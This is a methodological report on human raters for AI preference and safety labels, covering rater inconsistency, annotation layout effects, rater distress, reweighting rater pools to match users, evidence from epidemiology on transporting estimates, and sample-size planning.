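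These proportions cover only ratings that had already changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. PRISM participants also saw several models' answers to their opening prompt, so an ordinary greeting might have scored higher beside a bad answer than beside a good one.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

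In two of the three pairs, these individual differences almost cancelled out, and the average score changed by about a point or less. In the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65, so a developer who collected labels for only one version would get a different result depending on which version they used. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the higher-scoring version's "rapidly increase reactivity" may sound more like sabotage than the other version's "maximize reactor power output".

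### What filtering inconsistent raters removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. They measure inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

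The half of annotators with lower ratios, who were more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret because it may combine two counts. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If it does combine them, filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

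The ratio may also measure something other than inconsistency, because it doesn't use repeated items. Someone who scores every prompt about animal cruelty 100 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who scores a mild prompt 40 and a graphic one 90 looks less consistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. So the filter could favour people who treat a whole theme as harmful over people who distinguish between degrees of harm, which might explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

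Filtering could also change the pool's demographic make-up. In an analysis of 97 PluriHarms annotators, age, race, gender, education and politics explained little of the variation in the ratio, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't specific to particular groups. But women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than other annotators', or about half a standard deviation of the remaining differences between annotators. If that gap is real, even a gap this small would matter to a developer who keeps only the more consistent half of the pool, because a pool that was 50% women would become about 41% women. The estimate isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, but 97 people are too few to rule out a shift of that size.

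A developer who filters a pool and finds that the average has changed therefore can't tell how much of the change comes from removing unstable labels and how much from changing the mix of people. The developer could isolate the demographic part by comparing the pool's make-up before and after filtering and then weighting the remaining raters, but this wouldn't restore the more lenient views that the filter removed.

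### Layout, wording and guidelines

Random assignment better separates the effect of the task from differences between raters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans from Prolific to one of five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. All read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
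| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Changing the layout moved each share by about 7 percentage points, which is as large as many of the errors calculated earlier for a pool split 80–20 between groups that are equal in size in the target population. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which produced the fewest labels of both kinds, is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks.

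They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels agreed less with the other four models (0.68–0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those four did with one another (0.86–0.90). But models were no more accurate on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the effect of the layout.

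Later experiments extended this to preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a delivery game with fixed points for each outcome, so everyone had the same goal, and asked them to compare pairs of routes. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. When the screen showed the points each route had earned, people's choices followed the points more closely. When it showed how far each route fell short of the best possible play, their choices followed that instead. Training people to use one of these standards also changed their choices, as did changing only the wording of the question in some settings.

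Instructions and layout therefore affect what the labels measure. If a company rewrites its guidelines halfway through a project, the labels from before and after may measure different things, even if the same people gave them all.

### Fatigue and distress

Evidence conflicts on whether raters' labels change as they tire. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, people got faster over 20 comparisons, but their average ratings didn't drift. The tweet labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when that question came in the second half of the task (54.4% against 59.0%), and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. Both tasks were far shorter than a commercial rater's working week.

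*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress changes which responses raters prefer. Under this hypothesis, raters who repeatedly read about abuse or suicide, under pressure and with little support, start to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a validating reply by δ, the pool's average rate of choosing that reply rises by f × δ. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, an even split becomes 53–47. The reward model's best-fitting score for the validating reply rises by 0.12 relative to the other reply, and with the τ of 0.1 used earlier, training would more than triple the odds of the validating reply. Weighting the labels by age or country would not remove the shift if the same conditions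 affected every group.

The paper has no rater data yet. It relies on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, whose work may differ from comparing chatbot answers. Its most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires companies' records of what each rater saw and when.

The audit plan examines models' outputs. Researchers would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3. This could show whether the measurements work, but a model can become more validating for many reasons, including a deliberate choice by its developer.

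### When a trained rater may judge better

A developer may prefer a rater's judgement to a user's, although this report has so far treated a difference between their labels as an error in the rater's. A user who asks about a drug dose may like a confident but wrong answer, while a rater with medical training and time to check it would reject it. When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, as in one case Coyne describes, guidelines are supposed to make them answer differently from users.

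Quick reactions can also reward things that people don't mention when asked what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. Response length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey of priorities hadn't asked about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for deliberately shaping how people express their preferences, so that their choices better match what the learning algorithm assumes, without trying to change what they want.

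Payment and instructions don't guarantee careful judgement, though. The paid raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues also favoured longer responses. Those who read them spent an average of 79 seconds on each comparison, which is enough time to read two short answers but rarely enough to check a medical claim.

The case for relying on the rater rather than the user is strongest where someone can check the answer, as with facts or dangerous instructions, and weakest for questions such as whether a reply was comforting, because the user knows something that training could not teach an outsider.

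### What "transfer" has to include

A developer who wants to know how users react in ordinary use has two gaps to close:

pool average − users' average in ordinary use = (raters on the task − users on the task) + (users on the task − users in ordinary use)

Weighting can reduce only the gap in the first bracket, and it can increase the total error. Suppose 50% of raters call a reply unsafe, 58% of users would call it unsafe on the same task, and 50% of users would object to it in ordinary use. The raw figure is correct only because the raters are more lenient than users and the task makes people stricter, so the two errors cancel. Perfect weighting would raise the estimate to 58%, which is 8 points too high.

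The target quantity must therefore specify both the population and the conditions of judgement. If it is the share of users who would call a reply unsafe *after reading the company's guidelines*, the gap in the second bracket is intended, and the company needs only to correct for who the raters are. It can then report the share of its users who would judge the reply unsafe under its rules, but it can't present that figure as the share who would object if they met the reply in their own conversations.

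## How can a transfer be checked, and what data would it take?

The direct way to check a correction is to have a random sample of users label items that the rater pool has already judged, then compare their labels with the corrected pool's predictions. If the users do the same task under the same guidelines as the raters, this comparison tests only whether the correction accounts for who the raters are. To test a prediction about ordinary use, the developer has to collect users' labels inside the product.

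### How many users a test needs

For a single item, the number of users is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / margin²

Here s is the share of users who call the item unsafe, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The product s(1 − s) is largest, at 0.25, when users split evenly, so a margin of 5 percentage points requires at most 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 people.

The prediction is uncertain too. In the lynching conversation from DICES, the weighted estimate had a standard error of 6.1 points. Even an unbiased correction could differ from the answers of 385 users by up to 13 points by chance. Adding more users would hardly reduce this margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the pool's 104 raters.

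Measuring users' views of one item to within 5 points takes 385 labels, and a developer who has those labels has little need of the pool's labels for that item. The test is more useful if it covers a random sample of items and shows whether to trust the transfer method on thousands of others. Measuring 200 items to within 5 points each would take 77,000 labels, but 4,000 labels, or 20 per item, are enough to test the method on them.

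Suppose 200 users each judge 20 of 200 items, so that each item gets 20 labels. The observed share for a single item then has a standard error of about 11 points, but these errors largely cancel when averaged across all the items. If any two labels from the same user have a correlation of 0.1 after allowing for the items, and the rater pool is large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible, the average difference between predicted and observed shares has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

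Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average, so the developer should also square the differences:

average of (predicted − observed)² = average squared error of the predictions + sampling variance of the observed shares

With 20 labels on evenly divided items, the last term is 0.25/20 = 0.0125. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.0269 for the raw pool and 0.0189 for the corrected one. Subtracting 0.0125 leaves 0.0144 and 0.0064, which correspond to typical errors of 12 and 8 points, so the correction removed a third of the error. The 8 could plausibly be anything from 5 to 10.

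Measuring each item precisely would use the same 4,000 labels on only ten items. But using too few labels per item is also inefficient. The most efficient number for detecting a typical error of b is about 0.25/b², which is 39 for an error of 8 points (b = 0.08). Using 20 per item is almost as efficient and lets the developer test about twice as many items.

The invited users also have to respond. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, note that response rates in the best American telephone surveys now routinely fall below 10%. If so few users accept a chatbot company's invitation, the test sample is another group of volunteers who may not represent the other users. The company could offer more money to a random subset of the people who ignored the invitation, then see whether their labels differ from the volunteers' labels.

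### What such tests found outside AI

Epidemiologists have had more practice at this, though less than the size of their literature suggests. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies that moved an estimate to a different population. Forty-four mainly presented new methods, and only 20 applied existing methods to a practical question. Of those 20, nine had full treatment and outcome data for the target population, two had partial data, and nine had none, so the researchers couldn't check their answer.

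Three of the studies that could check it calculated

share of gap explained = (transported estimate − source estimate) / (target estimate − source estimate)

If 60% of a rater pool and 48% of users call an item unsafe, and the corrected estimate is 54%, the correction closes half the gap. This fraction is negative if the correction moves the estimate away from the users' figure, and it means little if the original gap was small.

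Manke-Reimers and colleagues did not count how often adjustment closed the gap, and the individual results are mixed. *Bringing context into focus* (Rudolph, 2018) describes tests on Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to families in five American cities. The researchers predicted how the vouchers had affected school dropout in Los Angeles, using full data from Boston and the Los Angeles data without its outcomes. The prediction was close to the real result, so the difference between the cities seems to have come largely from who lived in them. For major depression, accounting for the mix of people did not help explain why the vouchers' effects differed between cities. Because success with one outcome did not guarantee success with another, even within one experiment, a developer who has tested a correction on offensive language would have to test it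 again on medical advice.

Neophytou, Aalborg and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Differences in Cohort Analyses of the Relationship between Secondhand Smoke Exposure*, had less success. Across five groups of mothers and babies, the estimated effect of second-hand smoke on birth weight ranged from a loss of 167 grams to a gain of 42 grams. In two of the four pairs of groups they compared, adjustment "only minimally explained" the difference. They suspect that unmeasured traits, local conditions and biases in the original studies contributed to it.

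*Transportability of Overall Survival Estimates From US to Canadian Patients* (Ramagopalan, Popat and colleagues, 2022) adjusted American survival rates for advanced lung cancer to match the characteristics of Canadian patients. The adjusted rates differed from the Canadian ones by an average of 0.56 percentage points for chemotherapy and 4.54 for the drug pembrolizumab. As a check, the study also used a deliberately mismatched model, which was off by 6.64 points and gave a survival curve of the wrong shape. The chemotherapy error is small, but the pembrolizumab error is not much smaller than the mismatched model's. Even a small error doesn't show that the adjustment helped, because survival in the two countries might have been similar to begin with. A developer transferring rater labels should therefore always report the raw pool's error beside the corrected pool's.

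*Evaluating transportability of overall survival estimates from US to UK populations* (Jonsson, Kent and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with Britain. After adjustment, median survival on chemotherapy was 7.7 months in the United States and 8.1 in Britain. Comparing only the medians would have missed a later difference. After about a year, a larger share of the American patients were still alive, perhaps because more of them went on to a second treatment.

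### How much recorded traits explain

An experiment run the same way at many sites allows many such tests at once. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Is it who you are or where you are?*, re-examined three experiments on job training for welfare recipients, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. They weighted each site's participants to the same mix of 23 characteristics, such as past earnings and schooling. This explained only about 10% of the variation in the training's effect between sites. The result may be too pessimistic for labels, since job markets and training staff differ between towns, while raters everywhere read the same text.

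Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested adjustment on 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology and moral judgement experiments. They took pairs of sites, set aside the outcomes at one, and predicted its result from the other after adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and politics. The 95% prediction intervals contained the real result less than 95% of the time, so the recorded traits did not fully account for the differences between sites. Sometimes the intervals did worse than ones that ignored those differences, because the adjustment made the predictions look more certain than they were.

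But Jin and colleagues also found a pattern that could help when no outcomes are available. They measured how far two sites differed on the recorded traits and how much of the difference in results those traits left unexplained, both in standard deviations. The second number was usually smaller. Suppose 65% of a rater pool and 50% of users are under 40, and age is the only recorded trait. The 15-point difference is about 0.31 standard deviations, so by this rule the gap that remains after adjusting for age would usually be less than about 15 points on an evenly divided item.

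I wouldn't carry the rule over to rater pools, for three reasons that become clear from how it works.

 

Jin and colleagues limit the rule to studies whose organisers tried to keep everything the same, and warn against using it where recruitment differs, as it does between paid raters and users. Their explanation for the pattern also depends partly on both sites assigning treatments at random in the same way, whereas the share of people who call one item unsafe involves no random assignment. If a pool matched the users on every recorded trait, the measured difference between them would be zero, so the rule would predict no remaining gap. But Pew's volunteer panels were still off by 7.6 points on average after demographic weighting.

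### Tests with existing rating data

A developer with no access to users can still try to predict one rater pool from another. With HUMAINE, for example, a researcher could set aside the British votes, weight the American participants to match the British ones, and see how well the weighted American votes predict the British ranking. The same procedure works for votes from two recruitment platforms or two different years.

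If a correction can't transfer labels from one group of paid raters to another, it probably can't transfer them to users either. Success is less informative, because users may still differ from both groups in whatever leads people to take rating work.

Repeating a study with new raters shows how much labels change when the developer doesn't intend to change anything. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 96 raters in the United States and India judge 990 chatbot conversations, with 40 raters per conversation. Four months later they repeated the task with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part the first time. The two rounds had 173 different raters in total, the same number as the larger DICES set, which probably combines them.

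On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 of the 40 votes. Even with a split of 25 to 15, five of those raters picked at random would reach the opposite majority about a quarter of the time. Five labels per item are therefore too few to tell whether another pool really disagrees with a project's own raters about such a conversation.

Eleven of the 19 returning raters contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. An average rater answered about 10,000 questions per round, so ten contradictions is very few, but 3,199 is a lot. The returning raters were also unrepresentative of the first 96, since 14 of the 19 came from the smaller of the two recruitment platforms, which had supplied only 25 of the 96.

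The paper's abstract reports significant differences between platforms, but its results section describes them as not statistically significant. The smaller platform had so few raters that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Aroyo and colleagues did not report how often a conversation's verdict changed between rounds, which would have been the most useful result for anyone planning a transfer. If raters are evenly divided on a conversation, the results of two rounds of 40 raters would differ by more than 11 percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone. A correction can therefore be expected to predict a new pool's ratings only about as well as a repeat of the study would.

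### Can a language model stand in for missing raters?

If a rater pool lacks a group, a developer could ask a language model to answer as members of that group would. Computer simulations of public opinion predate language models. Simmons and Hare note that John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign used a computer model that sorted voters into 480 types and simulated their reactions to policies.

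In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested how much demographic detail helps models predict ratings. They asked five small open models how a person with certain traits would rate a text, trying every combination of the traits in each of five datasets. They measured agreement with the real raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agreement was generally highest when the prompt listed one to three of the rater's traits, and fell when it listed them all. On toxicity, Mistral's model scored 0.276 with no traits and 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ. On politeness, though, four of the five models did best with no traits, and adding race lowered the Llama model's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

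Even the gains are probably overstated. The toxicity dataset has eight traits, which make 28 possible pairs but only one full set, so the best pair had many more chances to score well by luck. A developer couldn't repeat the search for a missing group, because there would be no labels to score the combinations against. Choosing the traits that most influence people's labels wouldn't work either, because a trait's influence did not predict whether mentioning it would help a model.

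Simulated raters may work better than Kamruzzaman and colleagues' results suggest. The models they tested have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and far larger ones may do better. They also scored agreement with individual labels, which can stay low even when a model predicts a group's average well. A developer can test the averages by hiding the labels of a group in the pool, simulating that group, and comparing the simulated average with the real one. But success with older Americans would be weak evidence about people who speak only Bengali. Adding simulated labels to a doubly robust estimate is safer, but it requires real labels, which a missing group doesn't have.

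### What to collect

The rater traits worth recording are those that predict labels and whose distribution among users the developer can find out. More than half of the 20 applied studies that Manke-Reimers and colleagues reviewed reported no specific method for choosing traits. For a chatbot, a reasonable list would be age, ethnicity, education, country, first language, politics and how often the person uses chatbots. Two or three questions about attitudes, such as views on offensive speech, would cover some of what demographics miss. Raters should answer these questions at sign-up, before the items they label can influence their answers, and the wording should match the survey that describes the users.

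The developer should assign items to raters at random within each group and have every rater in every pool judge a common set of perhaps 50 items.

Some raters should work in more than one pool or round. If their labels change along with everyone else's, the cause is more likely to be the guidelines or the layout than the new raters. Nineteen shared raters are too few to check this on a single item. If people change about a third of their answers even when the guidelines and layout stay the same, the change in the share of 19 raters giving an item a particular label has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The developer would need more shared raters or an average over many items.

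Every extra trait recorded makes raters easier to identify. In the earlier example of 1,500 raters spread evenly over combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, education and politics, about 12% would be the only person with their combination, and also recording which of five regions each rater lives in would raise that to 66%. Anyone who knew that a colleague had taken part could then look up the colleague's answers about race or religion. A company can reduce the risk by publishing broader categories and keeping the exact traits in a separate file with restricted access. Letting raters decline to answer also protects them, but it leaves gaps in the data, and the people who decline may judge differently from those who answer.

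The company needs much less information about its users, because raking requires only totals. An anonymous survey of a random sample can provide these, so the company doesn't need to attach anyone's politics to their account.

### When to recruit instead of reweighting

Lu and colleagues warn that weighting can produce extreme estimates when the two populations barely overlap. Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only 5% of a pool of 400 raters. Each of its 20 raters gets a weight of 6, and the effective sample size falls to about 173. The table shows what another 100 raters would add.

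| Pool | Raters from the group | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 400 | 20 | 173 |
| 100 more from the usual source | 25 | 216 |
| 100 more from the missing group | 120 | 490 |

Recruiting from the group adds about seven times as much precision, so it is the better choice unless those raters cost more than seven times as much. If 20% of the pool were from the group, weighting would reduce precision only slightly and there would be less reason to recruit. If the pool had nobody from the group, recruiting would be the only way to get labels from its members.

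Where the new raters come from also matters. Hiring more 70-year-olds who already do online tasks makes the estimate for older people more precise, but it doesn't reduce the bias that arises if they differ from other older users. To reduce that bias, the company has to recruit people who would never have signed up as raters, for instance by inviting randomly chosen older users within the chatbot and paying them enough that most accept.
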